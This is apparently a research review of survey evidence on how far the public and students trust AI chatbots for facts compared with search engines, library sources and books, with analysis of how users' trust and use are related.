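| US adults who have seen AI summaries, August 2026 | Information in the summaries | 58% | Eddy |
| People in nine countries who used AI for factual questions, August–September 2026 | The answers | 75% | Simon |
| People in the same nine countries who used AI for news | The answers | 72% | Simon |
| People in many countries who use chatbots for news, 2026 | AI-generated news | 44% | The Decoder |
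| British people who search with AI, 2026 | Information from AI assistants | 49% | STM Agency |
| UK adults who search with AI, September 2025 | Results of AI search tools in general | 47% | Which? |
| UK users of ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, September 2025 | What that tool tells them | 70–72% | Which? |

The two Which? results are the most instructive because they come from the same survey in the same week. For AI search tools in general, users could say they trusted the results to a great extent, a reasonable extent, some extent, or little or not at all. The 47% figure includes only people who chose "great" or "reasonable". Another 35% chose "some", so it would be equally accurate to report that 82% of users have at least some trust in AI search. For particular tools, Which? asked "do you trust what it tells you" and counted those who answered "a fair amount" or "a lot".

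Differences in who answered can't explain much of the jump from 47% to about 70%. The ChatGPT question went to 1,901 people and the general question to 2,092, so the two groups were mostly the same people. The remaining explanations are the labels on the scale and the subject of the question, since people can be wary of "AI search tools" in general but comfortable with a product they have chosen to use.

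The gap between 44% and 72% for news is harder to explain, since the Reuters Institute ran both surveys in the same year, though in different countries. "AI-generated news" may also make people think of machine-written articles on a news site, while the 72% is for answers to people's own questions.

None of the seven rows includes a rating of search engines. A figure of 75% for AI in one survey and 77% for search engines in another does not show that the public trusts the two equally. Where the surveys can be compared, their results are consistent: most people who use AI for a purpose trust it moderately for that purpose, and people who rate both trust search engines more.

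Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, studied the same comparison in *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search* (2025), which reports on 24 in-depth interviews that YouGov conducted with adult internet users. Interviews like these can show how people reason about an AI answer and a list of links, but 24 people are far too few to estimate what share of the public trusts either.

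### Differences between countries

YouGov found that 48% of online searchers in the US and 54% in Britain use AI in searches, the two lowest rates in the survey. India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates had the highest, at 89% each. These are rates of use, not a ranking of trust, although the US is last on both.

Some of the spread probably comes from who answers surveys in each country. YouGov's *How is AI changing the way urban Indians search for information?* (2026) describes a sample of just over 1,000 people in cities, and those who fill in online questionnaires are likely to be younger, better educated and keener on new technology than Indians as a whole. In Britain and the US, where nearly everyone is online, such samples differ less from the population. So the gap between 89% and 48% overstates how far the countries differ, though I would not expect a better sample to reverse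 the order.

People in some countries also give higher trust ratings in general. Britons trust AI assistants three points more than Americans do and search engines seven points more, so Britain is more trusting of both but has a wider gap between them. Without Indians' ratings of search engines, we can't tell whether they are unusually trusting of AI or of online sources generally. The same problem applies to the Reuters Institute's 2025 finding that AI summaries had far higher net trust in Argentina than in the UK.

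### Differences between age groups

Pollsters have published much more about whether young people use AI than about whether they believe it. In the Which? survey, 75% of UK adults aged 18 to 34 used AI tools to search, compared with 24% of those aged 65 and over. Among US adults under 30, 76% see AI summaries often or extremely often, compared with 33% of those 65 and older. The share is 71% among college graduates and 52% among other adults.

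In Britain, Millennials, who are now roughly 30 to 45, were the most likely to have used an AI assistant for searching in the past month, at 42%, compared with 35% of Gen Z, the youngest adults. Millennials were also the most likely to do so in the US. STM Agency suggests this is because people balancing work and family value the time saved. That is plausible, but YouGov's percentages don't test it.

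People's opinions of AI answers vary less with age than their use of AI does. Pew found no major age differences in how useful people think AI summaries are, except that people over 65 were less likely to call them extremely or very useful. That result covers only people who have seen the summaries, and older people who have seen them may be more at ease online than most people their age.

Young people use AI more, but they are also more pessimistic about it overall. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports a February 2026 Pew survey in which 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those 50 and over. People who hold that view may still trust AI's factual answers.

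Trust in AI varies with knowledge of it as well as with age. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey included a test of AI knowledge drawn from 52 true-or-false statements. According to fg-zettelkasten, people who scored higher were more aware of AI tools, but among people equally aware of them, higher scorers used and trusted AI slightly less. Knowledge of AI's limitations accounted for the difference.

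### Health, politics, shopping and everyday facts

Health seems to be the high-stakes subject on which people are most willing to use chatbots. KFF, an American health policy research organization, found in 2026 that 29% of US adults used AI for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. Of those users, 56% were confident they could tell whether health information from chatbots was true, and younger adults were more confident than older ones. This is confidence in their own judgment, so someone who trusts chatbots very little may still feel safe using them because they expect to spot the mistakes.

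ABC News also reports Pew's finding that 20% use chatbots for medical advice. The article describes this as a share of chatbot users, but it appears to be a share of all adults, like Pew's 42% for information searches. If so, about two in five chatbot users use them for medical advice.

In the Which? survey, 19% of UK adults who search with AI said they often or always use it as a substitute for advice from a healthcare professional, as did 30% of those aged 18 to 34. The overall shares were 17% for financial advice and 13% for legal advice. People may do this because of cost or waiting times even if they don't much trust the answers, and a question about how often they do it can't separate those motives.

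Only 8% of US adults, however, were asking chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). Low use might reflect distrust, a lack of interest in the elections, or satisfaction with other sources. In 2025, Simon and colleagues found that trust in AI answers about health or politics was conditional.

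Few people start their shopping with AI, and few in Germany trust it for shopping. Which? found that people rely on traditional search engines at least as much as on AI tools for nearly every kind of decision. The exceptions were drafting text, which a search engine can't do, and managing money.

Use therefore varies much more by subject than trust among users does. Simon's percentages for factual questions, advice and news are within four points of each other. We would expect this if people mainly use chatbots for subjects on which they already trust them. Someone who trusts chatbots on recipes but not on elections will ask about recipes, and the results will include only their good opinion. A fair comparison of trust across subjects would ask everyone about every subject, including those they would never ask a chatbot about.

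### What has changed since 2024

Several organizations have each repeated a survey question in at least two years, though most of these questions are about use rather than trust. The table gives the main series. The 18% for weekly use in 2024 comes from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which looks back at the earlier surveys.

| Question | Who answered | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
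|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI in the past week | Adults in six countries | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Used it to get information in the past week | Adults in six countries | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Used it for news in the past week | Adults in six countries | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| See AI summaries often or extremely often | US adults | – | 45% | 59% |
| Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | US adults | – | 9% | 15% |
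| Use AI for health information at least monthly | US adults | 17% | – | 29% |
| Have at least some trust in AI summaries | US adults who have seen them | – | 53% | 58% |

Only the last row measures trust in information. That measure rose by about a tenth of its 2025 level, while use for information in the six countries rose by more than half, though two surveys are thin evidence for a trend. The people who took up AI most recently may also have been more skeptical than the early users, which would hold the average down even if everyone came to trust AI more. That possibility can't be ruled out from Pew's published percentages.

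Morning Consult's tracking of AI brands shows that trust fell between April 2025 and April 2026 while use rose. Of the 198 industries and other categories the company follows, AI had the tenth-highest distrust, adjusted for how well known each one is. This and the Pew result can both be correct, because Morning Consult asks about brands, not facts. Many people may now think less of AI companies but find the answers somewhat better. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* likewise reports worries about privacy and trust, though half the population uses AI weekly.

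Ipsos (2026) added AI chatbots to the seventh edition of its Global Trustworthiness Index, a repeated international survey. This should soon make it possible to compare trust in chatbots and other parties over time. The 2026 result is the first for chatbots, so the index can't show whether trust in them is rising until at least the next edition.

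## How do students rank chatbots, search engines, library sources and books?

Students who need information still turn to search engines more often than to chatbots, and those who have rated both score search engines higher on average. Chatbots already rank above library catalogs. Books are much harder to rank because very few researchers list them as an option. Most student surveys ask about use, usefulness or satisfaction, so they measure trust only indirectly.

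### Search engines and chatbots in two American surveys

Lund, Warren and Teel (2026), in *Measuring University Students' Satisfaction with Traditional Search Engines and Generative AI Tools*, surveyed 236 students at US universities in 2025 about how satisfied they were with the ability of search engines and generative AI to provide information about jobs, coursework, topics they were studying, the weather and the news. Answers ran from 0 ("never satisfied") to 4 ("always satisfied"). Search engines averaged 3.12, close to "often satisfied," and generative AI averaged 2.11, close to "sometimes."

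A minority of the students account for nearly all of the gap between search engines and AI. Lund and colleagues used cluster analysis, which groups people with similar answers, and found two groups. One group, 41% of the students, gave search engines an average rating of 3.48 and AI 1.08. The other 59% rated the two almost the same, at 2.88 for search engines and 2.82 for AI.

Lund and colleagues point out that no group liked AI and disliked search engines. Such students may still exist, because a group that rates the tools equally on average can contain some people who prefer AI and others who prefer Google.

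Students who used AI more often were also more satisfied with it (a correlation of 0.58), but a single survey can't show whether use makes students more satisfied or satisfaction makes them use it more. After allowing for how often students used AI, international students scored it 0.82 points higher than domestic students did, and graduate students scored it 0.53 points lower than undergraduates did. By the researchers' formula, a domestic graduate student who never uses AI would give it about 1.1, and an international undergraduate who uses it 20 times a month would give it about 3.3.

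Lund and colleagues used a convenience sample, made up of students they could reach who were willing to answer. International students made up 57% of it, which probably raised the score for AI. Graduate students were also overrepresented, which probably lowered it. Some of the published breakdowns can't be right. They report that 64% of women and 52% of men prefer search engines, but that only 41% of all students do. The overall averages are safer to use than the subgroup figures.

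The paper also distinguishes satisfaction from trust. A student could be unhappy with a chatbot's outdated weather forecast and still believe what it says about photosynthesis.

Lund and Teel have published a companion article with other co-authors that adds library databases to the comparison. *New Journal Article* (Price, 2026) reprints its abstract. The companion article also has 236 respondents, so it very probably reports the same survey and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. It covers use, preference, perceived relevance and satisfaction, and concludes that search engines such as Google remain dominant, that AI is a growing part of how students find information, and that younger and international students are especially likely to use AI for academic work. It describes AI as both a complement and a competitor to search engines and university libraries. The abstract doesn't give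 a rank for library databases.

Erica Shusas of Drexel University and Andrea Forte of the University of Michigan surveyed 199 university students about a range of subjects for *University Students' Use and Assessment of Chatbots as an Information Resource* (2025). They found that students made few distinctions between chatbots and search engines for most topics.

The two results are closer than they look, since 59% of the students in the Lund survey also rated the tools about equally. But the Drexel survey found no large group that strongly prefers Google. Different students or questions could explain that, and a survey of 199 people can also miss moderate differences.

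### Reading lists, library catalogs and AI at European universities

The survey with the widest choice of sources comes from CIVICA, an alliance of ten European universities. CIVICA sent it to 72,000 students in November 2025 and got 2,294 replies, or about 3%. With so few replies, the students who answered may well care more about finding information than those who didn't. About half of the respondents were master's students, 43% were bachelor's students and 4% were doctoral students. The survey covers students in the humanities and social sciences, whereas the Lund sample is mostly scientists.

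The internet was the most common starting point for exploring a subject, at 71%, mostly through general search engines. Generative AI followed at 61%, then reading lists from teachers at 59% and library catalogs at 38%. CIVICA's summary ranks AI second, behind reading lists, but its own figures show AI two points ahead, so the two are best treated as level.

These shares change a lot with the level of study. Among master's students, 67% prefer general search engines and 63% prefer AI, compared with 49% and 35% of doctoral students. Doctoral students rely more on academic search engines such as Google Scholar, which 76% of them prefer. The doctoral figures come from only about 90 people. The subject matters at least as much, since 70% of economics students use AI to find information, compared with 32% of history students. CIVICA doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that historians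 work from particular documents, which a chatbot's summary can't replace.

The order also changes with the task. When CIVICA asked students what they do when they run into difficulty, 33% said they turn to teachers, 29% to generative AI and 13% to an internet search. Students in difficulty usually want an explanation, which a chatbot can give. The same students still start most of their searching on the internet, so CIVICA's conclusion that AI has overtaken traditional searching in three years is true for getting help with difficulties but not for searching in general.

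In the CIVICA survey, most students considered AI relatively reliable for translation (86%), summaries (71%) and understanding complex concepts (69%). Far fewer considered it reliable for finding scientific articles (38%) or suggesting sources (32%). These students seem to trust chatbots to explain or reword material but not to find sources. Students weren't asked the same question about Google or the library, so we can't tell how much of that distrust is specific to AI.

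Library use is weak evidence of trust in library sources. Of the students surveyed, 81% use a library. They most value having a quiet place to work (75%), ahead of digital resources (48%) and borrowing books (39%). Among students who don't use a library, 38% cite complicated access and 34% don't know what the library offers. CIVICA reports that students trust university libraries but publishes no percentage.

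One small study has tested trust in librarians themselves. In *From human to AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave 146 students a librarian's and ChatGPT's answers to five reference questions from five disciplines, without telling them which was which. The students trusted the two about equally, but the study doesn't show whether they would if they knew the source of each answer, as they ordinarily do.

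### From the Harvard survey to the present

In an earlier study, Deschenes and McMahon (2024), of Harvard Library, surveyed 360 Harvard students between 16 October and 6 November 2023. They recruited students through email lists and at tables around campus, with a raffle for gift cards. About 66% disagreed that the information chatbots generate is trustworthy enough to use for academic work, and 59% disagreed that the tools themselves are trustworthy enough to be part of the process. The most common worries were that the information might be wrong (89%) and that its source was unclear (83%).

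"Trustworthy enough for academic work" is a high bar, and many of the same students would presumably have said that an ordinary web page doesn't meet it either. Deschenes and McMahon didn't ask about search engines, so their survey shows that Harvard students were wary of chatbots in 2023, but not whether they trusted Google more.

The students were much more willing to trust a hypothetical chatbot maintained by Harvard than existing ones. Deschenes and McMahon found that 68% would consider such a tool at least somewhat trustworthy. It would probably use much the same kind of model as commercial chatbots, so part of the distrust of those chatbots seems to be about who runs them. People may also be more trusting of a tool whose mistakes they have never seen.

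In late 2025, roughly two in three students in CIVICA's survey did not consider AI reliable for suggesting research sources, which matches the Harvard figure. In the same survey, 70% named inaccurate information as a risk of AI. CIVICA and Harvard asked different questions of different students in different countries, so the match isn't evidence that opinion has stayed the same.

Students' use of AI has changed far more clearly. In the Harvard survey, 59% of students had used generative AI for academic work. In Britain, the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, repeats a national survey sponsored by Kortext, a company that sells digital textbooks. The *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026) covers 1,054 full-time undergraduates who responded in December 2025. Stephenson and Armstrong's *New HEPI and Kortext Report* reports that 95% use AI in some form and 94% use it to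 support work that counts toward their degree. In the 2024 survey, 66% used AI at all.

The students HEPI surveyed use AI more to understand information than to find it. According to The Decoder, 61% use it in assessed work to have concepts explained and 49% to summarize articles, but only 36% use it to search the internet. Similarly, 73% of the AI users CIVICA surveyed use it to understand complex content and 72% for summaries. So nearly universal use of AI doesn't mean that nearly every student looks up facts in a chatbot. A student may well paste in a library article and ask what it means, in which case the facts come from the article.

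### School pupils

The best evidence on school-age pupils comes from Germany's JIM study, which has followed teenagers' media habits since 1998. Glöckler, Feierabend and colleagues (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, report the 2025 study, which surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 German-speaking young people aged 12 to 19 in June and July, half by telephone and half online. In total, 57% agreed completely or largely that you can trust the information from AI, but only 6% agreed completely.

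People tend to agree with survey statements, so 57% may be a little high. But the teenagers didn't agree with everything, since only 37% said the subject of AI worried them.

Trust hardly varied between groups. It was 59% among boys and 56% among girls, and 56% at the Gymnasium, the academic type of secondary school, compared with 60% at other secondary schools. It was 59% in every age group except 16- and 17-year-olds, where it was 52%. Glöckler and colleagues describe that group as somewhat more reserved, but each age group had about 300 people, so the seven-point gap could be due to chance.

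Search engines were still the teenagers' most common way to look things up. More than two thirds used them regularly, and four in ten regularly used ChatGPT, which came second. Glöckler and colleagues note that some of these searches indirectly involve AI because of AI summaries.

Among teenagers who used AI, the share who used it to find information rose from 43% in 2024 to 70% in 2025. The share of teenagers who used AI also rose, from 62% to 91%. Multiplying the two shares for each year gives the share of all teenagers who used AI to find information, which rose from about 27% to about 64%.

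The 2026 study again had 1,200 respondents, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI, Messenger oder Bücher* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Als Lernhilfe oder Freundin* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the teenagers surveyed see AI chatbots as a search engine, so asking whether they trust search engines more than chatbots may not mean much to them. In some age groups, over 40% also see chatbots as an adviser.

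In Switzerland, two thirds of 12- to 19-year-olds use generative AI for research, up from less than a quarter two years earlier, according to *Studie* (Hagen, 2026).

Pew Research Center (2026) found that 57% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots to search for information and 54% to get help with schoolwork. The survey ran from 25 September to 9 October 2025 with 1,458 teenagers and their parents, according to eWeek's *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows*. About half of all the teenagers described chatbots as at least somewhat helpful with schoolwork, and only 3% as of little or no help. Almost all the rest had never used them for schoolwork, so these ratings come from users. Students can find a chatbot helpful even when its answers are wrong, particularly if they want to finish an essay quickly.

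### The reasons students give

Interviews show students' reasons for these rankings better than percentages do. The fullest account is in *Choosing Between an LLM versus Search for Learning* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the 20 students who studied one topic with Google and another with ChatGPT. The topics, how the internet works and how the electricity grid works, were unfamiliar to these business school students. They had ten minutes with each tool and then explained how much they trusted it and why.

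Divekar and colleagues chose participants partly for their high self-rated AI skills, so these students probably viewed chatbots more favorably than most. The paper includes every reason that came up, even if only one student gave it, so it shows the range of reasons but not how common each one is.

Students who favored Google did so in large part because they could see where information came from and choose among the pages. One used two government websites and avoided Wikipedia because anyone can edit it. Another picked a page because it belonged to HP, a company the student knew. A student who called Google more reliable complained that ChatGPT wouldn't really give direct links even on request. One participant was "more inclined to trust a random user on a random forum" than ChatGPT, and admitted that this was strange.

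One student avoided ChatGPT when looking for "actual facts" because it had got some of them wrong before. Others said they trusted Google because they had used it all their lives and had learned to sort good results from bad, a reason that has as much to do with their own skill as with the search engine.

Google's faults made ChatGPT more appealing. Advertisements at the top of the results made one student distrust Google. Another, overwhelmed by the number of results, wondered "do I trust myself" to pick the right one, as well as whether to trust Google. ChatGPT gave a single answer in plain language, and some students felt more confident talking about a topic afterwards because they had understood it. The later paper by Divekar and colleagues on the same interviews quotes a student who described having "practically a teacher on my computer."

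An explanation can be clear and still wrong, so understanding it is a poor reason to believe it. Some of the students knew this, including one who said that ChatGPT is easier to trust if you already have some background, because otherwise "you can never tell if it's wrong or not." By that reasoning, students can trust a chatbot most safely on subjects they already know something about, where they need it least.

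Eight interviews followed the 199-student survey. Shusas and Forte (2025), in *ChatGPT Is Actually My Friend*, report that students valued chatbots for their versatility, single answers, and emotional support. Only the single answers have much to do with facts, and one of Divekar's students saw getting a single answer as a drawback because it left no other options to compare.

Some of these reasons are already dated, because most chatbots can now link to web pages and AI summaries often appear above Google's results. A student interviewed today might still prefer Google, but for partly different reasons.

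### Where books come

The table lists the survey questions that compare AI with other sources. Books appear in only two of the five rows.

| Who answered | What they were asked | Search engines or web | AI | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US students, 2025 (Lund and colleagues) | Satisfaction with the information, 0 to 4 | 3.12 | 2.11 | not asked |
| European students, 2025 (CIVICA) | Most useful or relevant resources for their work | 56% | 35% | 36% |
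| European students, 2025 (CIVICA) | What they do when they run into difficulty | 13% | 29% | no figure |
| German 12- to 19-year-olds, 2025 (Glöckler and colleagues) | What they regularly use to look things up | over two thirds | four in ten | no figure |
| Germans aged 15 to 29, 2026 (Allensbach) | What they usually do to learn more about a current topic | 84% | 53% | 29% |

The last row comes from the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organization. *Kommunikation mit der Gen Z* (Köcher, 2026) presents the institute's results for young people without giving the sample size. Respondents could choose several answers. Asking family, friends or colleagues (69%) and watching YouTube videos (64%) also ranked above AI. Wikipedia (41%) ranked above books, which ranked above television reports, newspapers and podcasts.

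"Books" means something different in each survey. CIVICA's question about usefulness refers to books recommended by teachers, which students rank level with AI. These are mostly course reading, and the recommendation may matter more than the format. CIVICA's students follow their teachers' advice above all else, so they might rank a recommended website just as high. Allensbach's option was "books or articles," which could include a post on a website. Neither survey asks separately about textbooks, library books or reference works such as encyclopedias, although people might well trust them to different degrees.

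CIVICA also asked how often students use books, but not whether they trust them. Only 14% use printed books often or all the time, and 73% rarely or never do, while 22% use e-books frequently. Seven in ten master's students said they mostly read summaries of books and articles instead of the whole text. News4teachers' *JIM-Studie zum Lernen und zur Mediennutzung Jugendlicher* (2026) reports that fewer and fewer younger German teenagers read books regularly, but most of that reading is presumably for pleasure.

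Low use doesn't show low trust. In the Allensbach survey, only 19% of respondents read newspaper or magazine reports when they want to know more about a topic, but 60% consider printed newspapers and magazines trustworthy. Something similar could easily be true of books. Allensbach left books out of the list of 13 news sources that it asked young people to rate for importance, and if it used the same list for its question about trust, respondents couldn't say whether they trust books.

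That list included AI programs, but they weren't among the ten most trusted sources. The tenth had 29%, so AI had at most that. In the JIM study, 57% of a somewhat younger group agreed that AI's information can be trusted. Both results can be right because the questions differed. The JIM teenagers judged one statement about AI in general, while the Allensbach respondents picked the trustworthy sources on current events from a list that also included television news and their own families. A source that seems acceptable by itself can seem less trustworthy next to those. We don't know how either group would have judged books.

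Only the George Mason University question covers both books and reliability, and it offers "technology" instead of chatbots or search engines. The polls of the general public in the previous section give no figures for books. There is therefore too little evidence to rank books above or below chatbots or search engines for trust. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusions that young people consult books less often than either, and that European students consider the books their teachers recommend about as useful as AI.

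## Do people who use chatbots for facts also trust them?

People who use chatbots for a purpose trust them for it far more than other people do, but many users still don't say they trust them. In the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, which covers dozens of countries, 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust news from them, compared with 17% of everyone else and 20% overall. The other 56% of these users either distrust the tool or take no side.

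The gap between users and non-users also appears outside news. *Exploring temporal and cross national patterns*, based on online surveys in 2023 and 2024, found that in all seven countries surveyed, people who used ChatGPT to look up science trusted generative AI more than non-users did. Chen, Deng and Ahmed (2026), in *Trust in ChatGPT for political information consumption*, found that frequent users also trusted ChatGPT more for political information.

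### What the three percentages imply

The Reuters Institute's percentages are enough to work out how many people are users. If u is the share of users, then 44% of u plus 17% of the rest must come to 20%:

44u + 17(1 − u) = 20, so 27u = 3, and u is about 11%.

Because of rounding, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 15%, but 11% is close to the 10% who said they had used a chatbot for news in the past week. So "users" here must mean people who get news from chatbots. Many more people use chatbots only for other things. The Institute counts them as non-users, so the 17% includes their opinions as well as those of people who avoid chatbots altogether.

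The first column of figures in this table applies the percentages to 100 people. The other two columns show what could happen if the number of users grew to 30.

| Out of every 100 people | Now | 30 users, and new users answer as present users do | 30 users, and nobody changes their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for news and trust them | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| Use them without saying they trust them | 6 | 17 | 17 |
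| Don't use them for news but trust them | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| Neither use them for news nor trust them | 74 | 58 | 63 |
| Total who trust them | 20 | 25 | 20 |

Three quarters of the people who trust chatbots for news don't use them for it. Most people already get news from newspapers, television or websites, so trusting a chatbot gives them little reason to switch.

The middle scenario shows how overall trust could rise without much change of opinion. If users grew from 11% to 30% of the population and each group kept its present level of trust, overall trust would rise to about 25%. A pollster could then report that trust had grown by a quarter, even though the whole increase came from new users.

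This assumes that new users will answer as current users do, which may be wrong. The last column shows what happens if the people who start using chatbots are mostly those who already trusted them. Overall trust stays at 20%, and trust among the remaining non-users falls to about 10% because the most trusting have become users.

A tracking survey by the research firm Conjointly gives a rough test, though it asks about AI software in general, not only chatbots. *Americans are using AI, but they still don’t trust it* reports that, over 14 waves since the end of 2023, between 26% and 35% of respondents agreed that software that uses AI is trustworthy, with no upward trend. On average, 44% of ChatGPT users agreed, compared with 20% of non-users. If new users had come to answer like the earlier ones, a 30-point rise in use would have added about seven points to the total. Use grew a great deal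 over those years but the total didn't rise, so either the newer users are less trusting than the early ones or the early ones have become less trusting. The gap between users and non-users also narrowed in late 2025, which fits both explanations.

### Does trust lead to use, or use to trust?

People may use chatbots because they trust them, or come to trust them by using them. Something else, such as confidence with technology, may also lead people to both use and trust them. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations, because users would report more trust than non-users in all three cases.

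The Reuters Institute favors the view that trust leads to use. In its podcast *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), the report's co-author Amy Ross Arguedas points out that a person has to open a chatbot and type something to get news from it, and people who distrust chatbots have little reason to do that. People often come across news on social media while doing something else, and the link between trust and use is weaker there, both between countries and between individuals. This argument is sensible, but it doesn't rule out that people also become more trusting after they start using chatbots.

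Some evidence from programming suggests that using AI can raise trust in it. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) surveyed the same students before they used GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests computer code, then shortly after they first used it and again after longer use. Right after first use, 49% said their trust had increased and 17% said it had decreased. After extended use, decreases became more common. A bad code suggestion often makes the program fail in front of the student, but a wrong date or population figure may never cause visible trouble, so experience might correct people's trust in a chatbot's facts more slowly.

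Interest in news and confidence with AI could also explain both trust and use. Among people who are extremely interested in news, 19% use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those who are not very interested. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* surveyed 934 people and controlled for factors including age, education and years of internet use. People who used generative AI more often trusted it more (a standardized coefficient of 0.31, where 0 means no relationship), but trust was much more strongly related to how highly people rated their own AI literacy (0.69). People who feel competent with AI may use it more and also worry less about its answers.

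Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at UK universities for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* and found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, but students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less. "AI literacy" can mean skill at getting useful answers, which probably raises trust, or knowledge of why answers go wrong, which probably lowers it.

### Following the same people over months

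Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can do better. In the longest, *From "usefulness" to "dependence"*, Zhang (2026) surveyed 524 students at three Chinese universities every six months from June 2024 to December 2025. Their average trust in AI language models, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.38, then 3.96, 3.92 and finally 4.49. Trust fell in the first six months, stayed low for the next six, and then rose to 0.11 points above where it began, a gain of about an eighth of the typical spread between students.

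Students who trusted AI more in June 2024 also had stronger intentions to keep using it 18 months later, with a standardized coefficient of 0.40. Zhang did not control for how strongly the students already intended to use AI at the start, so the result may only reflect those earlier intentions rather than trust leading to use. Zhang also measured students' intentions rather than their actual use.

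There are other reasons for caution. About 81% of the students were women, and 96% studied humanities or social sciences. All 524 completed all four surveys, which is very unusual over 18 months. Their concerns about the technology, including whether its content is accurate, fell at every wave, even though their trust fell too. This is hard to explain unless the trust score reflects things other than accuracy. One of its three statements is about platforms' official certification and security.

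An earlier Dutch panel, *A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption* (2024), surveyed 222 students who had already used ChatGPT, then surveyed them again eight months later. Trust fell here too, from 3.84 to 3.08 out of 7, and use fell from 3.67 to 3.05. Students whose trust dropped more also tended to reduce their use more. With only two surveys, the changes in trust and use cover the same eight months, so we can't tell which came first. Students who used ChatGPT more at the start tended to use it less than others at the end (a correlation of −0.25), the opposite of what we would expect if use were a habit.

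Trust fell in the early months of both panels, which suggests that it does not simply build up with experience. Every student in the panels had already used AI, so neither can show what happens when a non-user starts, which is the change that matters most for the gap between 44% and 17%.

A better design follows the same people over time, but it has yet to produce published results on this point. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes a panel that began with 1,007 Americans and had 434 left by the sixth wave. It measured people's trust in their favorite chatbot about every two months, to test whether changes in a person's trust come before changes in what they are willing to delegate to AI. According to *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, by Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, the surveys ran from September 2024 to July 2025,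 and the analysis was still in progress in January 2026. Because the outcome is willingness to delegate tasks and decisions, the results will bear only indirectly on trust in chatbots for facts.

### Why people use chatbots they don't trust

The reasons people give for using chatbots have little to do with accuracy. In the Digital News Report, the most common reason for using them for news was wanting more depth or explanation (42%), followed by speed (39%), summaries of complicated stories (36%) and feeling able to get an answer to any question (35%). None of the eight reasons the report lists is that chatbots are right more often than other sources.

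Convenience seems to matter even for very personal questions. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who regularly turn to AI for emotional support, and all 24 mentioned convenience as a reason. One called using AI "simpler than doing several Google searches." They wanted comfort or advice more than facts, but the comparison with Google would apply just as well to looking up facts.

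Using a less trusted source can be reasonable. Suppose a student thinks a chatbot is right 80% of the time and takes one minute, while a search is right 95% of the time and takes four. The chatbot saves three minutes but adds 15 percentage points of risk. Dividing 3 by 0.15 gives 20, so the chatbot is the better choice whenever a wrong answer would waste less than 20 minutes. The student would use it to check which year a film came out, but not when an exam starts. If each minute is worth twice as much the night before an essay is due, the student will accept a mistake that wastes up to 40 ordinary minutes, even though their trust in the chatbot hasn't changed.

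Interviews suggest that people think roughly this way. CNTI, an organization that studies news and technology, interviewed adults in the US and India who use chatbots at least weekly and keep up with current events. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, one American said they relied fully on chatbots only for things they didn't care much about. Well over half of the interviewees had received inaccurate information from chatbots, yet they kept using them. When an answer was wrong, they corrected the chatbot and asked again, and they were more patient with it than with the news media.

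People don't always limit chatbots to easy questions, however. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months. In the last survey, 74% used AI for difficult problems and 57% for simple ones, although their confidence that they could prove the answers right had declined for harder problems. This pilot study covered mathematical problems and had 21, 36 and 23 participants in the three surveys, not all the same people, so it can only illustrate how reliance might grow where checking is hardest.

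Some reports that people use AI without trusting it aren't about whether they trust its facts. The Next Web (2026) describes a widening gap between use and trust in Pew Research Center's surveys, but the distrust it cites concerns personal data, which 71% of Americans think AI will make less secure, and the institutions that govern AI.

### How often people say they check

The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 of the countries in its Digital News Report how often they click through to the original news sources. Of all respondents, 4% said they always or often do so from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media.

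This does not mean that chatbot users are especially careless. Only 9% of people in those countries use chatbots for news, so the 4% is about 44% of users. Because the figures are rounded, the real share could be from 37% to 53%. Chatbot users were also more likely than search or social media users to say they click to verify the news or learn about its source, and less likely to say they want more detail (51%, against 59% for search). These figures are all self-reported.

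### What tracked browsing shows

Browsing records show much less clicking. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 900 US adults who let an app record the web addresses they visited in March 2025. They ran 68,879 different Google searches. Pew repeated the searches in April and found that 18% produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
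|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits | – |
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

These percentages are shares of visits, whereas the survey percentages are shares of people, so they can't be compared directly, but they are hard to reconcile. If a third of people clicked a link after half of their searches with a summary, and everyone else never clicked, about 17% of those visits would lead to a click. Pew found about 9%, counting both kinds of link. People who say they "often" click must mean well under half the time, search less than other people, or overestimate how often they click.

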